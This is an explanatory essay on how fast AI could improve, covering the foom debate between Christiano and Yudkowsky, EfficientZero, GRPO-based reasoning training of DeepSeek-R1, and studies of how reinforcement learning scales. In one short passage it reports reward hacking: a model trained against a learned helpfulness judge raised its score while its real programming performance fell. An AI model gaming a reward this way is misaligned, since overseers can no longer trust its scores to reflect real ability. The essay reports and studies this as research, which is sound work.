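Hanson restated his view in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), arguing that foom would need three things that are each rare: a sudden advance, an advance that improves many abilities, and a powerful technology that one project keeps secret for long. One reader pointed out that sudden and broad advances may go together, since an AI that could improve itself would probably produce both. If each property has a 10 percent chance and they are independent, all three occur together one time in 1,000. If half of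 all broad advances are also sudden, the chance is one in 200, which is still low but five times as high.

### The argument from neglected fields

Christiano accepts that large jumps happen and tries to say where they are likely. He would be surprised by a giant leap on a problem that many people are working on with slow, steady progress. He adds that many people will usually be working on a problem if solving it is worth a lot of money. He presents both claims as tendencies with exceptions.

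In a September 2021 discussion with colleagues, Christiano argued that new technologies usually start out too weak to matter, so few people work on them. As they improve, they attract money, and progress becomes steadier because many teams are making many improvements. Go fits this pattern well, since few people had worked on it before DeepMind did.

Yudkowsky offered the Wright brothers' first aeroplane and the atomic bomb as counterexamples. Christiano replied that the aeroplane had to become much better before it was important, and that more people worked on it as it improved. He considered the bomb the closest to a real exception. But it took years and tens of billions of dollars, and the country that built it accounted, by his estimate, for about 35 percent of the world's spending on munitions.

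The weaker premise is that valuable fields attract many people in time. For that to happen, investors have to recognize the value before the decisive advance, and Yudkowsky doubts that they will. He gave the example of an investor who wants faster cheetahs and looks for other animals to copy. Early humans would have seemed irrelevant because they were slower than cheetahs. By the time humans could build something faster, they had already overtaken every other species. Similarly, the research that leads to AGI might remain neglected because its early versions earn less than more specialized technology.

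Christiano replied that even a mediocre general AI would be extremely valuable because it could speed up research. He therefore expects heavy investment years before AI can do everything. The two men disagree mainly about whether early versions of the decisive technology will be useful. So far, language models have fit Christiano's view, since they attracted huge investment while they still made many mistakes. In 2021 he could already point to companies raising tens of billions of dollars.

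People can also use neglect to explain away any jump after the fact. Christiano partly guarded against this by ranking fields in advance. In November 2021 he ranked language modelling and computer vision as far less neglected than research on learning Atari games quickly, which he considered at least a thousand times more neglected than anything close to transformative AI would be. He said that a major commercial application from a clever idea in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view.

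### EfficientZero as a test

That month the two men discussed a new result that seemed to test their disagreement. EfficientZero, which Ye and colleagues had built on MuZero, learned 26 Atari games from about two hours of play each. On a scale where random play scores 0 percent and a human tester 100 percent, its average score was 194 percent and its median 109 percent. The average is much higher because the system did extremely well at a few games. DQN, an earlier DeepMind system, had reached similar scores with 500 times as much play.

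Ye and colleagues made three changes to MuZero to create EfficientZero. MuZero's training gave its model little information about what happened on the screen, so one change adds a comparison between the hidden state the model predicts and the one it computes from the next screen. Each step of play then corrects at least a few hundred numbers in the model's prediction.

EfficientZero also predicts the total reward over several steps instead of the reward at each step. In the tennis-like game Pong, it's easy to see that a player who stands still will miss the ball, but hard to say when. The last change is that EfficientZero uses its model to re-estimate the values of positions from old games in the training data, because a weaker version of the system played those games and their rewards understate what the current version could achieve.

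Yudkowsky first thought that the result, if true, flatly contradicted Christiano's view. He saw MuZero as part of the most promising route to AGI, and DeepMind had put substantial effort into it, yet a small academic team seemed to have made it enormously more efficient. But the 500-fold gain was measured against DQN, an old system. Yudkowsky rightly asked how much more play the best earlier method would need to reach the same score.

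Nobody had measured this. In the online discussion *EfficientZero*, the writer Gwern made a rough estimate. With the same small amount of play, the version of MuZero that reuses old games scored about 50 percent and EfficientZero about 190 percent. If MuZero's score kept rising in proportion to the amount of play, it would need

190 / 50 = 3.8

times as much play to catch up. The true figure would be larger if MuZero's progress slowed down, which is common in Atari games.

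Christiano thought a fourfold gain was not unusual. He guessed that researchers had improved efficiency fourfold two years earlier and twofold the year after, which is eightfold in two years, or about 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, a fourfold gain is 1.3 years of progress, so EfficientZero would be about four months ahead of the trend. Because the field was already improving so quickly, a tenfold gain would have put it only 1.2 years ahead and a hundredfold gain 3.4 years, all far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

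Christiano also doubted that anyone had tried very hard before to learn from so little data. The best earlier method, SPR, came from a small academic group, and DeepMind hadn't designed MuZero for that purpose. EfficientZero largely combined SPR's better predictions with MuZero's search. If DeepMind had made a similar effort and failed, Christiano would have given a new team only a 10 to 20 percent chance of making big progress.

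Two other facts from the discussion between Christiano and Yudkowsky supported him. DeepMind published a similar method within days, so the academic team wasn't far ahead. Someone at DeepMind also said that colleagues had tried the idea earlier, found that it didn't help when data was plentiful, and dropped it for a while.

Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was normal for software and gave Christiano "a Bayes point", a small credit for the better prediction. He admitted that he had reacted to exciting news without allowing for how researchers present their results. But he noted that someone who predicts steady progress will be right most of the time even if progress consists of long quiet periods and occasional jumps. Christiano agreed that a single case should count for little.

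Yudkowsky also maintained that, even if EfficientZero could make a large gain because few people had worked on the problem, the final step to AGI might come from an equally neglected line of research. He was less worried about a method that does something four times more efficiently than about one that makes an impossible task possible with a lot of compute. Measures of efficiency can miss such a change, because no finite amount of compute would have let the old method do the task, so there is nothing to compare with.

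Yudkowsky's forecast was closer than Christiano's on a later question. In early 2022, Christiano wrote in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that he gave an AI an 8 percent chance of winning IMO gold by 2025, and that Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. After the 2025 results, Christiano confirmed that an AI had won gold. He had said that such a win would raise his probability of a very abrupt rise in AI abilities from 30 to 50 percent.

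The bet provides less evidence about neglected fields. Christiano had noted in advance that automated theorem proving had received little investment and had hardly any trend to extrapolate. The medals then went to general-purpose language models from two of the largest AI developers, and he expects major advances to come from developers like these. Epoch AI also found that the five problems the models solved were no harder than problems AI could already solve. Christiano was wrong about the date, but the medals didn't reflect a sudden leap in ability.

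### If AI research worked like self-play

In September 2021, Christiano conceded that progress would be extremely fast if AI systems improved AI the way AlphaZero improved at Go, but he didn't expect them to improve it that way. AI research would need to share several features of AlphaZero's training to work like self-play.

| What must hold | In AlphaZero's training | In AI research |
|---|---|---|
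| An exact score | The rules decide who won | Higher test scores don't always mean a more useful system |
| Cheap trials | 44 million chess games in nine hours | Testing an idea may require training a new model |
| More thinking gives better choices | Search finds better moves than the network alone | Longer reasoning must lead to better ideas and experiments |
| Few outside inputs | A simulator and a fixed set of chips | More chips, new data and often human judgement |
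| Plenty of room to improve | Random play was far below the best possible | Nobody knows how much better the methods can get |

The time that trials take is probably the biggest obstacle. If testing one idea takes a day and a laboratory can run 1,000 tests at once, 44 million tests would take about 120 years. An AI doing research would have to learn from far fewer trials than AlphaZero did, as human researchers do. Results like EfficientZero's suggest that AI systems can become much better at this, though learning Atari games is very different from designing experiments.

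AlphaZero got better at playing games, but its learning algorithm stayed the same. People made the changes that led from the first AlphaGo to AlphaZero, whereas in foom the AI would have to make such changes itself. Self-play with a fixed algorithm also needs more and more compute for the same gain. In Hex, each further 500 Elo points took ten times as much compute. An AI that improved its own learning algorithm might avoid this, provided the difficulty of finding new improvements didn't grow even faster.

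In the most extreme scenario that Christiano considered plausible, human researchers double AI's output every year until AI takes over the work. The next doubling takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on, so any number of further doublings fits into a single year. The result depends heavily on how long each doubling takes relative to the one before. If the first still takes six months but each later one takes 90 percent as long as the one before, ten doublings take a little over three years. If each takes 10 percent longer, they take eight years. AlphaZero's training doesn't provide a way to estimate this ratio for AI research.

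Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about how much warning there would be. Christiano imagines measuring how long an AI system would need to reach foom without human help, and guesses that this time halves every year. Falling from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so it would take about 13 years, or less if AI sped up the research along the way. Yudkowsky instead expects a threshold below which an AI makes no lasting progress alone, however long it runs, and above which progress soon becomes fast. He thought GPT-3 wouldn't reach foom even with a billion times longer to think.

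Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reported in his newsletter that scientists and executives from leading AI companies signed a statement in 2026 that those companies could be close to automating AI research, and that the effect on the pace of progress is hard to predict. Christiano had described one way progress could be even faster than in his extreme scenario. If only a few people worked on AI research, as with Go before DeepMind, a company could suddenly spend $10 billion and add a surge of investment to the effect of automation. A field that already receives huge investment has less room for such a surge.

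## How reinforcement learning trains language models to reason

A language model first learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then train it with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. This produces a reasoning model, which writes out long reasoning before it answers and does much better at mathematics and programming. Like AlphaZero, the model learns by trial and error, but the best-documented version of the method uses no opponent and no tree search. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new ability or brings out ability the model already gained in pretraining. The answer affects forecasts, because gains from bringing out existing ability would eventually run out.

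### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

The current wave began in September 2024 with o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares it with GPT-4o, an earlier model. With one attempt per problem, GPT-4o solved 9 percent of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students, and o1 solved 74 percent. On Codeforces, a programming contest site, GPT-4o reached a rating of 808 and o1 reached 1,673. The gain was much smaller on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where scores rose from 88.0 to 90.8 percent.

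OpenAI's charts show that o1's accuracy on AIME rises smoothly with the logarithm of compute, both in training and while answering. But the company didn't publish its algorithm. *o1 a technical primer* infers from the announcement that o1 learned in training to search within its own written reasoning, rather than running a separate search program.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed method in *DeepSeek-R1*, which describes two models built on the same pretrained network. R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, while R1 also learned from written examples.

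### One training step

Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several attempts at a problem. A program compares each attempt's answer with the known one, or runs the model's code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The learning algorithm then makes the successful attempts more likely.

The standard algorithm, according to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek also used. It judges each attempt against the others at the same problem. If attempt *i* receives reward r_i, its advantage is

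A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433, so

correct attempt: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ 1.73

wrong attempt: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

The update makes the two correct attempts more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. It reinforces a correct attempt most strongly when correct attempts are rare, as the table shows for groups of eight.

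| Correct attempts | Mean reward | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the rewards for that problem in that step. The standard deviation is also zero in these cases, so programs add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.

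Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the signal disappears on problems that are too hard for the model. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail 16 attempts in a row with probability 0.999^16, or about 98 percent.

The size of each update also has limits. GRPO adjusts the model to increase the group average of

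min(ρ_i · A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i) − β · D.

Here ρ_i is the new model's probability of writing attempt *i* divided by the old model's, and the clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, making a correct attempt more than 20 percent likelier does not increase the objective any further. The term D measures how much the model differs from a reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty for that difference.

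A single advantage value applies to a whole attempt, which may run to thousands of tokens (words or parts of words). If a correct solution includes a pointless detour, the update makes the detour more likely too. Useful steps stand out only over many attempts, because they appear more often in successes than in failures.

An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward partway through an attempt, much as AlphaZero's value output evaluates a position. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory and compute. DeepSeek also considered PPO's estimates unreliable for long reasoning, because the model may later correct an early mistake.

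### What the training did to R1-Zero

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a network with 671 billion parameters pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Its reinforcement learning run lasted 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. AlphaGo Zero played a similar number of games, 4.9 million, in its three-day run. R1-Zero's run took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs, and DeepSeek puts its cost at $202,000, excluding pretraining.

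During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and to 86.7 percent when DeepSeek took the most common answer from several attempts. On the hardest problems in MATH, another test, accuracy rose from about 55 to 90 percent. The model's answers grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no worked solutions to copy during this stage, but the researchers did intervene once. At step 8,200 they doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped.

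Two results make it less likely that R1-Zero and R1 scored well because they had memorized answers or learned from text written by o1. R1 solved 75 percent of the problems on the 2025 AIME, which took place after its training, while o1 solved 80 percent. The models' pretraining data included web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released before o1. That model then scored 22.3 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for a version trained to follow instructions.

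The strength of the pretrained model still mattered a great deal. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters didn't improve meaningfully on the AIME. Their answers got longer but became repetitive. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek began R1's training with thousands of readable examples, largely rewritten from R1-Zero's output. It then alternated reinforcement learning with supervised training on about 800,000 examples. The table compares both models with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same pretrained base but isn't a reasoning model.

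| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces rating (contest programming) | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software repairs) | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9% | 30.3% | 30.1% |
| IFEval (following format instructions) | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |

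R1-Zero made its large gains on the kinds of task it had practised. It became much worse than V3 at following format instructions, though R1's later training mostly fixed this. Performance on software repair improved little, even though tests can check the results. DeepSeek explains that it had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks because the tests take so long to run.

### The comparison with AlphaZero

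| Feature | AlphaZero | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting knowledge | The rules and a random network | Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens of text |
| Source of problems | Positions from its own games | Exam questions, contest problems and puzzles that DeepSeek collected |
| Opponent | Itself | None |
| Search during training | 800 simulations per move | 16 separate attempts per problem |
| Feedback | The result, plus the search's preferred moves in every position | One score for each attempt |
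| Exactness of reward | The rules decide who won | Exact for the final answer, but blind to the reasoning |
| Difficulty | Rises with the opponent | Fixed by the problem set |

R1-Zero couldn't have started from random weights as AlphaZero did. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that language has too many possible texts to explore from scratch. A Go player chooses among at most 361 points each move, while a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write ten billion different two-token sequences. Pretraining makes sensible attempts common enough to earn some rewards, but it also limits exploration. Almost every attempt resembles something the pretrained model would already write, and attempts that stray far from that are usually nonsense and score zero.

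DeepSeek tried to use AlphaZero's tree search in training and failed. It had the model split its answers into steps, searched over those steps with the help of a value network, and trained both the model and the value network on the results. Text has so many possible continuations that DeepSeek had to cap the number at each point, and the search then got stuck on mediocre solutions. The value network was also hard to train well enough to guide the search. Tree search did help a finished model answer questions, but it didn't produce the repeated improvement that AlphaZero achieved.

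Like AlphaZero's search, choosing among 16 attempts shifts the model toward the best of them. But AlphaZero's search can also find good moves that the network rated as unlikely.

A reward that checks only the final answer is incomplete, because a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. DeepSeek also left mathematical proofs out of training because a program couldn't easily check them. *SARL* (2026) describes this need for checkable answers as a bottleneck. Using a learned judge as the reward introduces another problem, called reward hacking. When DeepSeek trained a model against a network that scored helpfulness, the score kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell.

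A fixed set of problems becomes less useful for training as the model improves, unlike self-play, where the opponent improves too. Once a model solves a problem 99 percent of the time, all 16 attempts in a group succeed with probability 0.99^16, or about 85 percent. The model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt succeeds, so developers have to keep supplying harder problems.

R1-Zero's training therefore lacks three features that let AlphaZero improve without outside help after the start: an opponent that improves as it does, a search that reliably beats the network's own choices, and an endless supply of problems at the right level. It does change the inputs to progress, because it uses problems with checkable answers instead of worked solutions. But it still depends on pretraining, which relies on human writing.

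### The case that pretraining supplied the ability

Yue and colleagues tested whether trained models can solve anything their base models can't. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, a measure called pass@256. Training that raises its success rate per attempt from 1 to 60 percent makes the model far more useful but hardly changes pass@256.

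Reinforcement learning can raise a model's single-attempt score while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves problem A 10 percent of the time and problem B 2 percent of the time, and training changes these rates to 90 percent and zero. The average single-attempt score rises from 6 to 45 percent, but pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, falls from nearly 100 percent to 50 percent.

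Yue and colleagues found roughly this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. They compared base models of 7 billion to 32 billion parameters with their trained versions, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts increased. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. The table shows results from a single training run of a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, measured on problems it hadn't trained on.

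| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Results on individual problems fit the same account. One base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once. After reinforcement learning, it solved 19, all of which it had solved before. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which its base model hadn't solved.

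Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. The researchers read the reasoning for 25 school-level problems that a base model got right less than 5 percent of the time, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Programming tests are also nearly impossible to pass by guessing. Loss of variety doesn't fully explain why trained models solve fewer problems than base models over many attempts. When the researchers made a trained model's output as random as the base model's, it still solved fewer.

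By contrast, a small model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning, a method called distillation, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. So pass@k can detect new ability when training adds it.

These results come from fairly short training of fairly small models. The 450-step run used about 460,000 attempts, less than a tenth of R1-Zero's total. When the researchers increased the attempts per problem from 8 to 32, the trained model did slightly better at high *k* but still did worse than the base model. They left open whether much more training would reverse the result.

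### The replies from longer and better-aimed training

NVIDIA researchers investigated that possibility with ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), they argued that earlier tests had covered too few kinds of task and stopped before the models had time to explore. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that ProRL kept extending what the model could solve on some difficult programming and unfamiliar tasks, but that its gains levelled off on others.

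In a related NVIDIA report, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), prolonged training improved the scores of a model with 1.5 billion parameters by 54.8 percent on logic puzzles, 25.1 percent in science, 14.7 percent in mathematics and 13.9 percent in programming. The starting model had already learned from R1's reasoning, which probably left less to gain in mathematics and programming. Ordinary scores like these don't show whether the starting model could already solve the puzzles occasionally.

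NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the gains from prolonged training with ProRL also shrank after thousands of steps, and that performance then stalled or began to fall.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (June 2026) helps explain how both sides could be right. It followed individual problems through training instead of comparing totals. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, including some from a test outside the training data. But a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solved, so the total fell. A falling total therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing new. When the researchers restricted training updates to the hardest group of problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

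Cai and colleagues targeted problems that the model could not solve. They made 256 attempts at each training problem to identify those just beyond the model's ability. A stronger model then supplied worked solutions to about 20 problems near that boundary, after which the researchers applied ordinary GRPO. They ran three rounds of this process on each of five models with 7 billion or 8 billion parameters. On average, the method raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

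The base models had failed 538 test problems between them, and 226 of these became solvable. The number of unsolved problems fell only to 350, so about 38 previously solved problems must have become unsolved.

This is weaker evidence for reinforcement learning than it appears. Training on the worked solutions is a small amount of distillation, and the main comparison includes no model trained only on those solutions. Some of the starting scores also look too low. A model distilled from R1 scored zero on the 2024 AIME with one attempt per problem, although DeepSeek reported 55.5 percent for an older and slightly smaller distilled model. If the test settings lowered the base models' scores, some of the improvement may come from adapting to those settings.

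### What counts as a new ability

The disagreement is partly about definitions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) says training expands ability only if the trained model solves a problem that the base model couldn't solve with unlimited attempts. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so hardly any training would meet this definition.

A useful definition of a new ability has to depend on what a model could do before training in a realistic number of attempts, which is why researchers use limits such as 256. If any nonzero chance of success counted as already having an ability, AlphaZero's network would have known how to play chess before training, when it chose moves at random. A random player choosing among 30 moves has a 30^−40 chance, or about 1 in 10^59, of finding the best one 40 times in a row.

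With a realistic limit on the number of attempts, making existing skills more reliable can produce new abilities. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) found that base models could already perform single complex reasoning steps, and that reinforcement learning helped combine them into a coherent process. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps and the base model gets each right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95 percent, the model solves the problem about 36 percent of the time.

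Experiments with artificial tasks support this idea. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes studies that found large gains in pass@k on puzzles such as Countdown, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. In such tasks, researchers can separate the basic skills from their combinations. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) concludes from similar work that models may learn to combine skills from pretraining, but that it is unclear how far they can learn completely new ones.

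*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning contributes to new ability when search, interaction or new information changes what the model generates, but not when it only adjusts the probabilities of attempts the model already makes. On this view, AlphaZero could go so far beyond its starting point because it used search, and R1-Zero had no equivalent.

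The 2026 studies narrow the dispute but do not settle it. Short training on a fixed set of problems mostly makes models more reliable at producing solutions they could already find, though they lose some rare ones. Longer or better-targeted training lets models solve some problems they could not solve before. The models tested had at most 32 billion parameters, so the balance between these effects could differ in the largest models, which have more skills to combine.

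### What each answer implies for the rate of progress

If reinforcement learning only brings out existing ability, it produces a one-time gain for each pretrained model. Yue and colleagues treat the base model's pass@256 as a ceiling on that gain. In the run shown earlier, the trained model solved 28 percent of the problems in one attempt, and the ceiling was 69 percent. If developers closed this gap of about 41 points slowly, the improvement could last for years and look like a faster trend. Once the gap closed, further progress would depend on better pretraining. Each new pretrained model would raise the ceiling, and reinforcement learning would again add a gain. The long-run rate of progress would change only if that gain kept growing from one generation of models to the next.

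If reinforcement learning gives models new abilities, it could permanently speed up progress. Models would start to earn rewards on problems they couldn't solve before, and learning from those would bring harder problems within reach. But the speedup would last only if later rounds of this cycle brought as many new problems within reach as earlier ones, without requiring many more resources. ProRL's plateau is evidence that longer training alone doesn't achieve this, and Cai and colleagues' three rounds are too few to show a trend.

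Even if reinforcement learning only brings out abilities a large model already has, distillation can pass them to a smaller model that lacks them. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, and it solved 47.0 percent of the 2024 AIME. A model of the same kind solved 72.6 percent when it was trained on the larger R1's reasoning instead. Distillation helps weaker models catch up, but it can't help the leading model in this way because there is no stronger model to learn from.

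A developer can still train its next model on its best model's successful attempts, as DeepSeek did when it used R1-Zero's output to train R1. R1's AIME accuracy was only 1.9 percentage points higher than R1-Zero's, while its Codeforces rating was 585 points higher. DeepSeek also used other data and more reinforcement learning to train R1, so neither gain shows that developers can keep improving models by training each one on the previous one's output.

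## What more reinforcement learning buys in language models

Extra reinforcement learning improves a language model predictably for a while, and then the gains level off. Researchers can estimate this curve from the early part of a training run, at least for problems like those the model practises on. Comparing one generation of models with the next is harder, because reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer, and AI companies reveal little about how much they spend on reinforcement learning.

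### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours testing whether short training runs can predict long ones. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, held back 1,000 of them, and checked every 100 steps how often the model solved the held-back problems. Its pass rate R followed an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

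R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B).

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning so far, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

The table applies the formula to two invented training recipes. Both start at 20 percent with B = 1. The slow recipe has a ceiling of 60 percent and makes half its gain by 4,000 GPU-hours, while the fast one has a ceiling of 52 percent and makes half its gain by 2,000.

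| GPU-hours | Slow recipe, high ceiling | Fast recipe, low ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 33.3% | 36.0% |
| 4,000 | 40.0% | 41.3% |
| 8,000 | 46.7% | 45.6% |
| 16,000 | 52.0% | 48.4% |
| 64,000 | 57.6% | 51.0% |

The fast recipe scores higher until 6,000 GPU-hours, so a developer relying on a short test would choose the wrong one. Khatri and colleagues saw such reversals among real recipes. A fitted curve can reveal them in advance because it estimates a recipe's ceiling separately from how fast the recipe approaches it.

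In their longest run, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000, and the model's scores stayed close to the prediction. A larger model also followed its curve from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. Three runs of the same recipe gave ceilings within about two percentage points of each other.

Calculating the network's last layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. A different loss formula also raised it. So did larger batches and longer attempts, though both slowed early progress. The larger model had a much higher ceiling and surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the compute for reinforcement learning.

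Other choices mainly affected speed. In one setup, some GPUs kept generating new attempts while others updated the model, which reduced idle time and brought the model to nearly the same ceiling sooner. Changing how rewards were scaled made little difference to the ceiling or the speed.

Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and then undid one choice at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours for each test. Most versions reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in how fast they got there. Even the precision fix hardly mattered for the smaller model with the other improvements in place, probably because several of them prevent the same kind of instability.

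The ceiling of 61 percent is below the maximum score of 100 percent, so the maximum score doesn't cause the ceiling. The larger model and the better recipes had higher ceilings, which shows that the limit depends on the model and how developers train it. Forecasters therefore can't treat one measured ceiling as the limit of reinforcement learning.

### Predictions outside the training problems

Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to performance on problems from the same collection as the training problems. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test by measuring performance on a range of outside benchmarks. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on mathematics and some programming. They fitted curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute.

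The predictions worked well in mathematics but were less reliable in programming and planning. The researchers also compared the sigmoid with a straight line on a logarithmic scale of compute, and the two fitted about equally well over the first 200 steps. After that, the mathematics model followed the straight line more closely, while the model trained on both subjects levelled off as the sigmoid predicted.

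The middle of an S-curve looks almost straight, so a straight line over a limited range is weak evidence that gains will continue. This also applies to Meta's report on its 2026 model Muse Spark. According to Cheng and colleagues, the model's training scores rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of training steps.

The effect of pretraining matters more in the long run. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied it using small language models, with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, that learned chess. The models first learned to predict moves in human games, then trained on written lines of analysis, and finally practised on puzzles with a reward for a fully correct solution. Using chess made it feasible to test 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

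Models that predicted human moves better before reinforcement learning solved more puzzles after it. The rank correlation between move prediction and puzzle solving was 0.93 with the least reinforcement learning compute and 0.99 with the most. Models that had seen more pretraining data also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues found the same two patterns in a language model with 1 billion parameters that they trained on mathematical text.

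The long-run rate of progress rises only if reinforcement learning gives each new pretrained model a larger boost than the last. In these experiments, the boost grew only with the logarithm of the amount of pretraining data, so each equal increase required multiplying the data by the same factor. It is uncertain whether this continues in models hundreds of times larger.

The best division of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning also changed with the budget. At the smallest budgets, nearly all the compute should go to pretraining, because reinforcement learning achieves little with a weak model. Shen and colleagues fitted a formula that puts the best share for reinforcement learning at about 20 percent for a model with 50 million parameters and 28 percent for one with 680 million. These shares apply when the model gets one attempt at a puzzle. When it had 16 attempts, more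 pretraining often helped more than further reinforcement learning.

### Ord's argument that the returns are poor

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues that reinforcement learning yields low returns and that companies will soon be unable to afford more of it. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), he compares two charts OpenAI published with its o1 model. Giving the model 100 times more compute to answer raised its score on the AIME mathematics contest from about 20 to 80 percent. Giving it 100 times more reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33 to 66 percent.

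Ord concludes that scores rise half as steeply with reinforcement learning as with inference compute, so matching a 100-fold increase in inference compute takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Taken literally, his figures give about 4,300 times. A 100-fold increase adds 60 points for inference compute and 33 for reinforcement learning, so gaining 60 points through reinforcement learning takes about 3.6 tenfold increases. A later OpenAI chart covering o1 and its successor o3 supports the 10,000-fold estimate somewhat better, with the score rising from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

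Elo points allow a rough comparison with board games. Raising the success rate from 20 to 80 percent multiplies the odds of success by 16, which equals about 480 points if we treat each problem as an opponent. By Ord's rule, that is 120 points per tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, compared with 500 for self-play in Hex and 220 in Connect Four. An exam problem isn't really an opponent, so the comparison suggests only that language models gain less from a tenfold increase than self-play programs did.

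While reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the cost of training, even poor returns justified doing more of it. The table shows what another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning costs if pretraining stays the same.

| Reinforcement learning compute, relative to pretraining | After a tenfold increase | Total training compute rises by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.09 |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8 |
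| 100% | 1,000% | 5.5 |
| 1,000% | 10,000% | 9.2 |

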